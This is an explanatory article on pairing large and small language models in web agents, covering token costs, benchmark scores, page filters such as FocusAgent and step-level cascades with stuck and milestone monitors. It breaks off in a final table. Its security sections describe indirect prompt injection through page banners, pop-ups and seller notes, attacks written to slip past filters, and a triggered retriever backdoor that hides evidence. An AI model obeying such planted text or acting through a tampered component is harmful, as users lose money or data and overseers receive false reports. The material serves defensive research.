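# Large and small language models working together in web agents: cost, capability and security

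## Web agents, model sizes and the parts of a mixed pipeline

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites for a user. The user states a goal in ordinary words, the program shows the model a web page, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking or typing, which the program performs in a browser. People use web agents to order goods, fill in forms and collect information from many sites. Agents can be expensive to run because the model reads a page afresh at almost every action, so developers often build a mixed pipeline, which divides the work between a large, capable, expensive model and a small, cheap one. The small model may trim pages before the large one reads them, handle routine clicks, or complete a delegated part of the task and report back. This can save a good deal of money, but it also means that one model acts on text the other wrote, so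 mistakes or deception in that text can affect its actions.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address on her latest order. The agent works in a loop in which it observes the current page, chooses an action and executes it. It clicks "Orders" on the account page, then opens the newest order in the list. The order page shows the items, the old address, a note from the seller, a few customer reviews and a button labelled "Change address". The agent clicks the button, types the street and then the postcode into the form that opens, and clicks "Save". The page reloads with the new address, and the agent declares the task done. The task takes seven actions, counting the declaration.

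Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) formalize this loop in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, for agents that operate a desktop as well as a browser. At step t, the model receives an observation oₜ and the interaction history hₜ, and produces a short rationale rₜ and an executable action aₜ. The episode ends on success or after a fixed number of steps T. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions.

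The model receives the user's request, the latest page, and whatever part of the history the program keeps, rather than the whole website. If the agent had opened the billing form instead of the delivery form at the third step, every later action would still have looked sensible, and the agent would have reported success at the end.

### What the model reads

The program can present a page in three main forms. HTML is the page's complete source code, much of it layout instructions irrelevant to the task. An accessibility tree is a structured text version that browsers produce for screen readers, listing each element's role and label. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, including the layout, but the model must work out where on the image to click. The button in the example might appear in HTML as `<button id="addr-edit" class="btn btn-sm js-modal">Change address</button>`,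 inside several layers of other code, and in the accessibility tree as `button "Change address"`.

Even the tidier forms of a page are long, because a shop page includes menus, recommendations and reviews as well as the button the agent needs. Length is counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran several agent designs on a sample of 100 website tasks, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents built for browsing, which read accessibility trees, took in about 10,200 tokens per call on average. A design that could consult both the tree and a cleaned text version of the page took in 74,200, partly because it kept rereading the same page in one form to check the other. But this design completed 74.0% of the tasks, compared with an average of 54.7% for the browsing agents, at about twice the cost per call.

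Cutting a page down carelessly is worse than leaving it long. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, an agent that worked from cleaned text completed 26.4% of the tasks, while one that worked from accessibility trees completed 57.5%. Text extraction tends to remove buttons and input fields. Their own system completed 67.9% of the same tasks. It uses fixed rules, with no second model, to convert each page into labelled pieces of information and labelled actions that the agent can look up as needed. Ordinary software may therefore achieve part of the saving that a pipeline gets from using a small model to shorten pages.

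### What a task costs

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. The basic cost of a task is the sum over its steps:

C = Σₜ (input tokensₜ × input price + output tokensₜ × output price)

If each step of the seven-step address change uses 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the whole task uses 70,000 input tokens and 2,100 output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $0.56 and the output about $0.08, for a total of $0.64. GPT-5 mini, an older and much cheaper model, costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, so the same task costs about $0.02. Input accounts for most of the cost with both models.

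The example assumes that the model sees only the current page. If the program keeps every earlier page in the history, the model reads seven pages at the seventh step, and total input rises from 70,000 tokens to 280,000. Providers offset this by caching text the model has already processed and charging less for it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, which would cut the cost of reading with full history from $2.24 to about $0.60, excluding any charge for filling the cache. But a cache works for only one model. If a task switches models partway through, the second model has to read the history at full price, so a pipeline that switches often can lose some of its savings.

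In a mixed pipeline, each call is charged at the prices of the model that handles it, and the total includes calls to filters, routers and checkers. The formula does not include time. On web tasks, Wei and colleagues recorded 19.6 seconds per request for GPT-5.2, a large model from late 2025, and 3.9 seconds for AgentTrek-32B, a small model trained for browsing.

### How large is large?

Language models are usually classed as small or large by their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but there is no agreed cutoff. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reserves "small" for models with up to a few hundred million parameters. Steel.dev, a company that sells browser tools for agents and keeps a public table of agents' scores, classifies models with 4 to 40 billion parameters as small and those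 with more than 150 billion as large. When a model's maker does not disclose its size, Steel.dev classifies it by price, which puts GPT-5 mini in the middle class despite its name.

For a mixed pipeline the relative position matters more than the label. Wei and colleagues priced four models acting alone on web tasks. The small gpt-oss-20b completed 37.6% at a tenth of a cent per task, GPT-5 mini 55.0% at 5.3 cents, and GPT-5.2 60.1% at 33.5 cents, while AgentTrek-32B managed 30.3% at half a cent. GPT-5 mini serves as the large model in some of their pairs. Next to GPT-5.2 it would be the cheap one, at under a sixth of the cost for five points less success. (These are models from 2024 and 2025, and both the prices and the scores have since moved.)

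### Where a second model fits

A developer can put a second model in any of seven places. The table follows the address change through them.

| Role | Its part in the address change | What relies on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Page filter | Cuts the order page down to the lines about delivery | The acting model, which never sees the rest |
| Acting model | Picks the next click or keystroke | The browser, which executes it |
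| Planner | Breaks the request into finding the order, editing the form and saving | The acting model or a sub-agent |
| Sub-agent | Takes over the form and reports that the address is changed | The orchestrator, the model that holds the user's request |
| Router | Decides which model handles the request or the next step | Every later step |
| Checker | Compares the resulting page with the request | The decision to stop, continue or call a stronger model |
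| Teacher | Supplies worked examples or labels before the agent goes into use | The small model trained on them |

One model can fill several of these roles, and a role can pass from one model to another during a task, such as from a small acting model to a large one. Leading systems do both. Steel.dev's table shows that WebTactix, the top entry on one long-running web benchmark, uses the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 to plan, extract information and decide on actions. OpAgent, in second place, uses Gemini 3 Pro to plan, review and summarise, and a separate 72-billion-parameter model to find the right spot on the screen. WebChallenger, which ranks lower, uses a 32-billion-parameter model to run the task and a 7-billion-parameter model to describe images for it.

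*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives for such pairings besides cost: better performance from specialised models, privacy, and safety. For privacy, a small model on the user's device handles personal data and a large model in the cloud does the general reasoning. For safety, a small guard model acts as a kind of checker, screening the large model's inputs or outputs. Routers are also used for safety. When Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology safeguards flag requests to Claude Fable 5.2, many of those requests are sent to a less capable model instead.

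### Where untrusted text enters

On the example order page, the shop wrote the button and the form, a seller wrote the note, and strangers wrote the reviews. The model receives all of this and the user's request as one stream of tokens, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a page or file so that a model reading it follows the attacker instead of the user. The attacker needs access only to a page that the agent will read, not to the agent itself. Models differ in how easily such text misleads them.

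With a single model, this can go wrong in one place. In a mixed pipeline, the hostile text may reach the cheapest component first. For example, a page filter may keep a planted line from the seller's note and drop the real button, leaving the acting model to make a reasonable choice among the wrong options. Or a sub-agent handling the form may report that the shop needs the user's card number to confirm the change. The orchestrator has not seen the page. It receives only the report, from a component it relies on, with no indication that the claim came from a stranger's note.

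In both cases the small model is a misled component. The model itself is intact and will work normally on the next clean page. A tampered component is one the attacker has altered by changing the model's weights, its standing instructions, a data store it uses, or the gateway through which the program sends its calls. A tampered filter could drop the correct button on a page that contains no hostile text, and inspecting pages would not reveal why.

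A misled component and a tampered one may send the orchestrator the same false report, but the attacker needs different access in each case and the defender needs different remedies. Limiting what the model reads and what its output can trigger helps when a component is misled. To deal with tampering, the operator has to verify where the component came from and whether anyone has changed it. The two cases can overlap. If a misled agent saves a false note to a memory used in later tasks, the attacker has altered a data store without breaking into it.

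### The benchmarks and where agents stand

Most evidence about mixed pipelines comes from a few benchmarks, and a score on any of them means little without its date.

WebArena runs copies of realistic websites for shopping, discussion, software development, content management and maps. It has 812 tasks, and according to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), a program scores each one by checking either the agent's answer or the final state of the site. For the address change, it would check the shop's database. The best result in Steel.dev's table is 74.3%, which WebTactix achieved in February 2026 with 13 tasks left out. Scores may not be able to rise much further, because *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed tasks that three strong agents had all failed and found enough faulty answers and checks to limit scores to about 80%. Some groups repair the tasks themselves, as *Surfer 2* (2025) did with 71 of them,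 so two WebArena scores do not always come from exactly the same test.

*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 WebArena tasks, replaces loose text matching with stricter comparison, and adds checks on the state of the site behind the page. Kim and colleagues reported a recent high score of 67.9% on it in October 2026, just above the 67.3% for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The software around the model clearly affects the score, since OpenAI reports 65.4% for GPT-5.2 and Wei and colleagues measured 60.1% for the same model. These scores probably also understate what the best current models can do, since GPT-5.6 Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models on a harder desktop test.

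WorkArena, from the software company ServiceNow, covers routine office work on its platform, such as filling in forms, filtering lists and ordering from a catalogue. The score tables for Claude Fable 5.2 and those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement include neither WebArena nor WorkArena. The large developers now report scores on desktop tests instead.

The main benchmark is OSWorld, which gives the agent a full desktop in a virtual machine and uses a script to check the result. XLANG, the research group that maintains it, later fixed more than 300 reported problems and released the corrected version as OSWorld-Verified. In August 2026, the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results published by the web-agent company Yutori, listed the best system at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. OpenAI gives human performance as 72.4%. Small models have also improved quickly.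 Holo3, a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, scored 80.4% in April 2026, well above the 62.9% that the large Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in October 2025.

OSWorld 2.0 has longer workflows and gives partial credit, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier pass rates. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed a best full-completion rate of about 20.6% in July 2026. With partial credit, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September, at 77.9%. In November, Anthropic reported 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the offline tasks of version 2.1, compared with 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise from 77.9% to 89.3% probably comes from the change of test, since Fable 5.1 scores 83.5% on the newer version.

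Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score almost the same on the shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified, at 73.1% and 72.1%. On the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, with 500 steps allowed, Kimi K2.6 scores 22.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 41.5%. A cheaper model that matches a more expensive one on short tasks may therefore still be a poor substitute on long ones.

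## A small model that selects what the large model reads

A page filter cuts the cost of a web agent by giving the large model less to read. *Prune4Web* (2025) notes that an early version of the idea came with Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, where a separate language model ranked the elements of a page. Because the large model never receives what the filter drops, filtering could also protect the agent from hostile text, but it could make the agent fail on ordinary pages.

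### How FocusAgent works

*FOCUSAGENT* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1-mini to select what a larger model, either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7, reads. At every step, a program numbers the lines of the current page's accessibility tree and sends them to the small model, along with the user's goal and an instruction to pick out the lines that matter. The small model writes some reasoning and then a list of ranges, such as lines 57 to 77. The program deletes everything outside those ranges, leaves a short note wherever it has cut something, and sends the result to the large model, which chooses the action.

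Suppose the order page in the address change has 300 lines. The filter might keep the 20 lines around the delivery address and the "Change address" button, and drop the menus and reviews. The large model would read those 20 lines, with notes above and below giving the number of lines removed. On the next page, the process starts again from the full tree.

Only the line numbers in the filter's reply affect what the large model reads. The large model gets the page's original text, so a misled filter can keep the wrong lines or drop the right ones, but it can't add new text. A filter that summarised the page could add text, and its summary could obscure who wrote what.

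The wording of the filter's instructions affected the agent's success rate. On 114 tasks from WebArena's discussion site, a copy of Reddit, the agent completed 52.6% with instructions to keep any line the filter was unsure about, 47.8% with instructions to cut aggressively, and 39.5% with no guidance on doubtful lines. Each figure has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the 4.8-point gap between the first two could be chance, but the 13-point gap between the first and third probably isn't. Showing the filter the agent's earlier actions did not help (45.6%), so the final design leaves them out.

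### When filtering pays for itself

The filter has to read the whole page too, and someone has to pay for that. Let a page have N tokens, let p be the share that the filter removes, and let C_S and C_L be the input prices of the small and large models. Without a filter, reading the page costs C_L × N. With one, it costs

C_S × N + C_L × (1 − p) × N

The second amount is smaller only if p > C_S / C_L. Kerboua and colleagues used prices of $0.40 and $2 per million tokens, so the filter has to remove more than 0.4 / 2 = 20% of the page before it saves money. If it removes half, the cost of reading the page falls by 30% rather than 50%, because the filter's own reading adds back 20%.

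GPT-4.1 did slightly better on office tasks when the program kept the identifier and role of every dropped line (53.9%, against 51.5% when it deleted those lines entirely). But that version shortened pages by only 22%, so given the threshold above, it saves only about 2%.

Filtering is much easier to justify when the price gap is wider. At the prices used earlier for the address change, $0.25 for GPT-5 mini and $8 for Claude Fable 5.2, the filter saves money if it removes more than about 3% of the page. If it removed half of every page, the input cost for that task would fall from $0.56 to about $0.30. This assumes that the task still succeeds. The FocusAgent tests used older models with a narrower price gap.

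The formula leaves out the filter's written reasoning, which providers bill at the higher output price, and the parts of the large model's prompt that no filter shortens, such as its instructions and the record of past actions. These unshortened parts seem to matter in practice. On the 330 office tasks of WorkArena L1, the filter removed 51% of the page text, but GPT-4.1's input bill fell by only 39%. The combined bill for GPT-4.1's input and the filter's reading fell by 19%.

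The table gives the main results from Kerboua and colleagues, who used 381 of WebArena's 812 tasks. The costs are for input tokens over a whole run of the benchmark, at $2 per million for both large models.

| Large model | What it reads | WorkArena L1 success | Input cost | WebArena success | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Full tree | 53.0% | $55.60 | 36.5% | $59.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | Tree cut off at 5,000 tokens | 41.8% | $28.60 | 29.1% | $43.50 |
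| GPT-4.1 | Lines chosen by GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | $45.10 | 32.3% | $44.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | Lines chosen by GPT-5-mini | 51.8% | $38.10 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Full tree | 56.7% | $55.40 | 44.6% | $58.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lines chosen by GPT-4.1-mini | 52.7% | $46.90 | 39.9% | $42.60 |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, success rates were 1.5 to 4.7 points lower in all four pairings. Any one of these gaps could be noise, but all four are in the same direction. The pipeline still cost less per completed task. With GPT-4.1 on WebArena, that cost fell from about 42 cents to 36.

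A more capable filter can remove more text without making the agent fail more tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the large model on WorkArena, GPT-5-mini removed 61% of the page text and GPT-4.1-mini removed 51%, with about the same success rate. Kerboua and colleagues used the same price for both filters, so GPT-5-mini's lower cost in the table comes from the shorter pages.

A cheaper option is to drop the large model. GPT-4.1-mini, acting alone on the full tree, completed 47.9% of the WorkArena tasks and 31.3% of the WebArena tasks. The WebArena score is one point below the filtered pipeline's, well within the margin of error. If GPT-4.1-mini took about as many steps there, its input would have cost around $12, roughly the same as the filter's input in the pipeline. GPT-4.1 added another $32 to the pipeline's cost for that one-point difference. On WorkArena, it added 3.6 points for $34. A filter therefore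 makes most sense when the large model is clearly better at acting than the small one, and GPT-4.1 wasn't much better than GPT-4.1-mini on these tasks.

Ordinary search software did worse than the small model in these tests. Keyword search scored 40.6% on WorkArena and a search by similarity of meaning scored 40.3%, although both removed about as much text as the language-model filter. Both searches had a fixed limit of 2,000 tokens per page, while the language model could return more when a page needed it. They also matched words in the goal, and a button the agent needs next may share no words with the goal.

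Filtering also slows the agent down. GPT-4.1 took 2.5 seconds per step on its own, and the filter added 7.6 seconds to each step, or nearly a minute over a seven-step task. The small model is slower because it writes out its reasoning about a long page, while the large model reads a short one.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, measured much longer delays when they adapted the FocusAgent method to full HTML. Their filter was a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which took about 106 seconds per page on WorkArena. They also had a language model write and improve a pruning program in advance, using examples of what agents had needed on similar pages. The program ran in 0.1 seconds with no model call. It cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds and kept 84% of the original success rate. That is a larger loss than FocusAgent's, and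 a developer has to prepare the program for each kind of site, but the program may well be the better choice for a company whose agent visits the same few sites all day.

### What a filter leaves out

Kerboua and colleagues examined the 15 WorkArena tasks that GPT-4.1 had completed with the full page but failed with the filtered one. In about nine of them, the agent repeated the same clicks and scrolls until it reached the limit of 15 steps. One task was to order an iPad mini in a given colour and storage size. The filter kept the product listing but removed a "Preview" button that opens the configuration panel. The agent couldn't see the button, so it scrolled up and down looking for the options, and 11 of its 15 actions were repeats. Agents with the full page got out of such situations in three to nine steps.

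Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 18 such tasks, six of which involved reading values from charts. WorkArena stores these values in text labels attached to images, and the filter ranked those labels below the navigation menus. Claude answered four of the six in a single step each when given the full page, but with the filtered page it navigated to other parts of the site and used all 15 steps on each.

The large model is unlikely to notice either mistake. It can see from the note in the page that 181 lines are missing, but not that one of them is the button it needs. These agents could not ask for the full page when they got stuck, though a program could easily offer that option, for example after two identical actions in a row.

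A filter can keep 99% of the relevant details on a page and still make a task fail by dropping the one label that the next action depends on. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto and colleagues took successful runs, removed the page details that the agent had identified as relevant at a given step, and reran the task from there. When the task then failed, they narrowed the removed details down to a minimal set that still caused the failure. On WorkArena, these sets averaged 1.93 items, where an item is a piece of text, a tag or a single attribute.

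Comparisons with the "full page" also leave out one loss, because FocusAgent starts from the accessibility tree, which is already a shortened version of the page. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compares the tree with the HTML across a range of models on the same WorkArena tasks. GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of tasks with the tree and 73.3% with the HTML, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 52.4% to 67.0%. The small gpt-oss-20b did worse with the HTML, falling from 46.4% to 27.6%, partly because it referred to page elements that did not exist.

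Most of GPT-5.1's gain came from tasks that involve filtering and sorting lists. In the FocusAgent tests, GPT-4.1 completed only 6% of the filtering tasks and 15% of the sorting tasks, even without a filter on its input. The tree probably lacked something these tasks need, in which case no selection of its lines could have helped.

The case for filtering therefore changes as models improve. The HTML in those tests ran to about 57,000 tokens per step, compared with 6,700 for the tree, so a filter could save far more tokens. But stronger models make good use of the extra detail, and the small model doing the filtering would have to read long HTML, which small models handle badly. A developer with a strong main model should at least measure how much the full page helps before paying for a second model to shorten it.

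### Filtering as a defence

A filter that selects text by its relevance to the user's task may remove unrelated hostile text along with the menus and advertisements. Kerboua and colleagues tested this on the same 114 discussion-site tasks with attacks from DoomArena, a framework for testing agents under attack. The attacker controls part of the page and tries to send the agent to another web address. In the banner attack, the hostile text is in an image's description, which a person wouldn't see but the accessibility tree includes. In the pop-up attack, a dialog covers the page and the hostile text is in the label of its close button.

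The paper compares an unprotected agent, one with a guard model (GPT-4o) that stops the run when it detects an attack, and one with a filter.

| Attack | Protection | GPT-4.1: attack success | GPT-4.1: task success | Claude Sonnet 3.7: attack success | Claude Sonnet 3.7: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 51.8% | – | 61.4% |
| None | Guard | – | 46.5% | – | 55.3% |
| None | Filter | – | 51.8% | – | 61.4% |
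| Banner | None | 32.4% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 55.2% |
| Banner | Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Banner | Filter | 0.9% | 42.1% | 2.6% | 51.8% |
| Pop-up | None | 90.4% | 0% | 81.6% | 2.6% |
| Pop-up | Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pop-up | Filter | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

With GPT-4.1, the filter cut the success rate of banner attacks from 32.4% to 0.9%, and the agent completed more of its tasks. Claude resisted banners better than GPT-4.1 without the filter. Adding the filter prevented most of the remaining attacks, but task success fell from 55.2% to 51.8%. The few banner attacks that got past the filter mostly did so on nearly empty pages, such as an error page or a page showing a single image, where the filter had little to select except the hostile text.

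In the pop-up tests, the filter reduced attack success with GPT-4.1 from 90.4% to 1.0%, but the agent completed only 2.0% of its tasks. The filter had removed the pop-up from the text that GPT-4.1 read, but the pop-up was still open in the browser and blocked every click on the page behind it. The agent needed the close button to dismiss it, but that button carried the attack and had been removed with the rest of the pop-up. For the user, this is barely better than the guard, which completed no tasks but stopped at once, while the filtered agent kept working without being able to see what blocked it.

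These tests don't show how much of the protection came from filtering itself, because they used a different filter from the cost experiments. Its prompt included a warning that someone might be trying to steal information or trick it, and an instruction to remove "especially the attack information". The prompt also left out the rule to keep lines when in doubt. The large model was not given the warning. The published comparison doesn't include the two tests needed to separate these effects, which are running the ordinary filter under attack and giving an unfiltered GPT-4.1 the same warning.

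The report's tests may not support a guess, but I suspect the warning mattered more for pop-ups than for banners. The ordinary instructions tell the filter to keep buttons and anything else the agent can interact with, which would cover a pop-up's close button even without the warning.

It would be better to delete the pop-up's hostile words and leave the button, as Kerboua and colleagues suggest. *SPILLWAY* (2026) does something similar for agents that call software tools. Its fixed rules replace suspicious passages with a harmless marker before the model reads them, and keep the data that came before. One rule matches the template that the benchmark uses for its attacks, so a good score there is weaker evidence about attacks with other wording. *WebSentinel* (2026) uses a language model to check individual segments of a web page, such as a pop-up, and locate the contaminated one. Either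 approach could in principle let the agent keep the close button.

### Attacks written for the filter

The banner and pop-up texts contain instructions for "agents" in general to verify their identity at a help desk. These instructions are unrelated to a task like upvoting the newest post in a forum, so a filter that selects by relevance can easily remove them. A revised version of the FocusAgent paper adds a goal-drift attack, which takes its false goal from another task built on the same template. Because the false goal resembles the real one, it is harder to filter out by relevance. None of these attacks targets the filter's own instructions.

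An attacker who knew about the filter would need text that passes it and then misleads the large model. *PISanitizer* (2025), a defence for models that read long documents, looks for text that a model tends to follow, so an attacker has to write something that the main model will follow and the sanitiser's model will not. PISanitizer withstood both hand-written and automatically optimised attempts to do this. A relevance filter does not force the attacker to meet two conflicting requirements. In the address change, a seller's note about confirming the new address could look relevant to the filter and persuasive to the large model for the same reason.

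*SIEVE* (2025) tested a defence for agents in general against a model that knew the defence's scoring policy and rewrote each hostile text once to make the harmful action seem relevant and necessary to the task. Attack success rose only from 5.94% to 7.5%, and the agents' task success under attack fell from 43.8% to 38.4%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tested a filter model that strips injected instructions from data, using hand-written messages addressed to the filter, and fewer than 1% of them succeeded.

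Attacks succeed much more often when attackers can adapt them to the defence over several rounds. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this against each of 11 defences for browser agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, and about 92% of the attacks succeeded on average. None of the 11 was a relevance filter, so the study doesn't measure how well FocusAgent would hold up. But it is a good reason not to assume that a determined attacker would succeed only 1% of the time, as in the pop-up test.

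Having two models may still give some protection. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tuned page text to one small acting model, which read it through the accessibility tree. The attack succeeded at least 83% of the time on each of five sites but failed on two other models. Text tuned this closely to the large model might have no effect on the filter, which could then drop it. The researchers did not test an agent with a filter, however, and an attacker could also tune the text to both models.

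An attacker who tampers with the filter itself, rather than misleading it, can do harm just by making it leave something out. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) demonstrates this on search agents, which look up documents over several rounds. The attacker controls the retriever, the component that picks the documents, and trains it to rank irrelevant passages first when a question contains a certain trigger, so the agent no longer sees the supporting evidence. The attacker also trains the retriever on normal examples, which keeps it useful for other questions. A page filter altered in the same way could hide a cancellation notice or a cheaper offer on chosen pages only. An operator could check for this by running some pages unfiltered and comparing the agent's actions, but could detect it only if the sample included one of the chosen pages.

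## A small model that acts and a large model that takes over

In a cascade, the small model acts, and the large model takes over only when a check finds signs of trouble. Many clicks in a web task are routine, so a cascade can save more than a page filter, which shortens pages but leaves every action to the large model. But the check has to detect trouble before the small model sends a wrong form or uses up the steps allowed for the task.

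### Why one choice per request suits web tasks badly

Many routers for chat systems choose a model once, based on the wording of the request. That is reasonable for a question with a single answer, but the wording of a web task gives little indication of how hard the pages will be. The address change is easy if the shop has a plain form and much harder if the form rejects the user's postcode, and a router that chooses at the start has no information about the form.

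A small model's mistakes also remain after another model takes over. If the small model types the new address into the billing form and clicks "Save", the shop's records change, and the next model has to start from those. Wei and colleagues call this kind of failure silent drift, where each action still looks sensible but the agent is no longer pursuing the user's goal. The other common failure is a stall, in which the agent repeats actions that achieve nothing. EvoCUA-8B, a small model for desktop tasks, took 2.8 times as many steps in its failed runs as in its successful ones.

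Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, treat the choice of model as a series of decisions. Their router picks the small or the large model at every step so as to maximise

E[success − λ Σₜ c(aₜ)]

Here success is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, c(aₜ) is the cost of the model chosen at step t, and λ sets the weight given to cost. Before training the router, the researchers ran each model five times on every task. They labelled a task easy if the small model succeeded at least four times, and intractable if the large model failed every time. On an intractable task, the best policy is to use the small model throughout, which keeps the cost of failure low. The tests covered simulated science, household tasks and coding rather than websites, but any cascade that calls the large model whenever the small one struggles will also call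 it on tasks that neither can do.

### Inside a step-level cascade

Wei and colleagues built a cascade that reconsiders the choice of model after every step. The small model acts by default. Two monitors, each a text classifier with 149 million parameters, read a window of its latest outputs:

wₜ = {(r, a) at steps t − K + 1, …, t}

where r is the small model's short reason for a step and a is the action. In training, the window held the current step and up to five earlier ones. It contains no screenshots or page text, which makes the monitors cheap enough to run at every step. It also means that they know only what the small model wrote about the page, so a misled model that reports good progress may not alarm them.

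The stuck monitor computes a score from the window, and if the score reaches a threshold θ, the large model chooses the next action. In one example, an agent shopping for a game add-on opened a menu by accident and then spent several steps trying to close it instead of looking for the purchase button. A lower θ brings in the large model sooner but means more large-model steps to pay for. To avoid switching back and forth between the models, the system waits until a problem persists before handing over control and limits how long the large model keeps it.

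The stuck monitor would probably miss the billing-form mistake because it involves no repetition. The milestone monitor is meant to catch such mistakes. It uses the user's request and the window to estimate whether the agent has just completed a meaningful part of the task, such as reaching a form. When its score passes a second threshold, the large model receives the request, the reasons and actions since the last approved milestone, a screenshot from that milestone, and a current screenshot. The large model judges whether the recent steps have moved the task forward and whether the screen shows what the user intended. If both are true, the small model continues. Otherwise, the large model takes over.

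A check when the billing form opens would catch the mistake in time. If the check comes after "Save", the large model could still repair the record, but no later step can recall a payment or an email.

At a handoff, the system rewrites the small model's recent reasoning and actions in the format of the large model's own replies, so the large model can continue as if it had taken those steps itself. The large model sees the current page, but it also carries over any mistaken assumptions in the history.

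### What the cascade saved on web tasks

Wei and colleagues ran the cascade live on WebArena Verified. The last column gives the share of steps that the large model took.

| Small model | Large model | Success | Cost per task | Seconds per request | Steps by large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek-32B | – | 30.3% | $0.005 | 3.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 37.6% | $0.001 | 6.9 | – |
| – | GPT-5 mini | 55.0% | $0.053 | 11.1 | 100% |
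| – | GPT-5.2 | 60.1% | $0.335 | 19.6 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 mini | 51.3% | $0.027 | 8.5 | 69.4% |
| AgentTrek-32B | GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | $0.028 | 9.4 | 59.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | $0.211 | 12.2 | 66.9% |
| AgentTrek-32B | GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | $0.208 | 13.4 | 56.3% |

With AgentTrek-32B acting and GPT-5.2 able to take over, the agent completed 58.8% of the tasks at $0.208 per task, compared with 60.1% at $0.335 for GPT-5.2 alone. The combination cost 38% less, and the 1.3-point difference in completion rate could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 73% of the tasks and took more than half of all the steps.

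The cascade cost 49% less per step than GPT-5.2 alone, but it saved less per task because it needed an average of 12.0 steps where GPT-5.2 needed 9.9. The extra work a weaker model creates can cancel its savings. *Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from tests on exam questions, in which a compressed model produced text 45% faster but made so many mistakes that the average time to a solution rose from 50 to 85 seconds.

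Wei and colleagues also tested the monitors separately and found that each improved results on its own, but using both worked best on web and desktop tasks. The small model gpt-oss-20b gained more from the milestone monitor than from the stuck monitor, probably because it drifts more often than it gets stuck in loops.

A simpler design would skip the monitors and have the large model check progress every few steps. The researchers tried intervals of three, five and seven steps, and the best completed 52.5% of the web tasks at $0.24. It completed fewer tasks and cost more than the monitored cascade, and it also did worse than GPT-5 mini alone. Web tasks in these tests lasted only about ten steps, so a fixed schedule could easily miss the moment when the large model was needed. On the longer desktop tasks the gap was smaller, 55.1% against 58.2%.

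The stuck monitor agreed closely with the GPT-5.2 labels it learned from. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found, was 91.5%. The milestone monitor scored only 62.0%. About 41% of its alarms were false, each triggering an unnecessary check, and it missed 35% of the milestones, which lets drift continue. Its accuracy was 94.1%, but a monitor that never fired would have reached about 93%, since the figures imply that only about 7% of steps were milestones.

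Even the 62% may overstate the monitor's performance. GPT-5.2 labelled every run five times, and the researchers dropped any step that it had flagged only once or twice, which removed the ambiguous cases from the test. The test data also came from EvoCUA-8B, the desktop model, so the score doesn't measure how well the monitor spots milestones on websites.

### Comparison with one mid-priced model

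Comparing the cascade only with GPT-5.2 favors the cascade, because a developer who wants to save money could also use a cheaper model alone. The best cascade completed 3.8 percentage points more of the web tasks than GPT-5 mini alone, but it cost almost four times as much.

The cascades can be compared with a baseline that sends each whole task at random to GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2, without monitors. If 55% of the tasks went to GPT-5.2, the average cost would be $0.208, the same as for the AgentTrek cascade, and the success rate would be about 57.8%. The AgentTrek cascade's success rate is one percentage point higher. The cascade that pairs gpt-oss-20b with GPT-5.2 does no better than a random mix at the same price, which would complete about 57.9% of tasks.

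The cascades built on GPT-5 mini do much better on this test. AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5 mini completed 52.3% of tasks at 2.8 cents, while a random mix of gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini would complete about 47% at the same cost. The cascade costs roughly half as much as GPT-5 mini alone, but its completion rate is 2.7 points lower.

On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the choice of large model mattered more than the cascade.

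| Small model | Large model | Success | Cost per task | Seconds per request | Steps by large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 30.8% | $0.018 | 3.9 | – |
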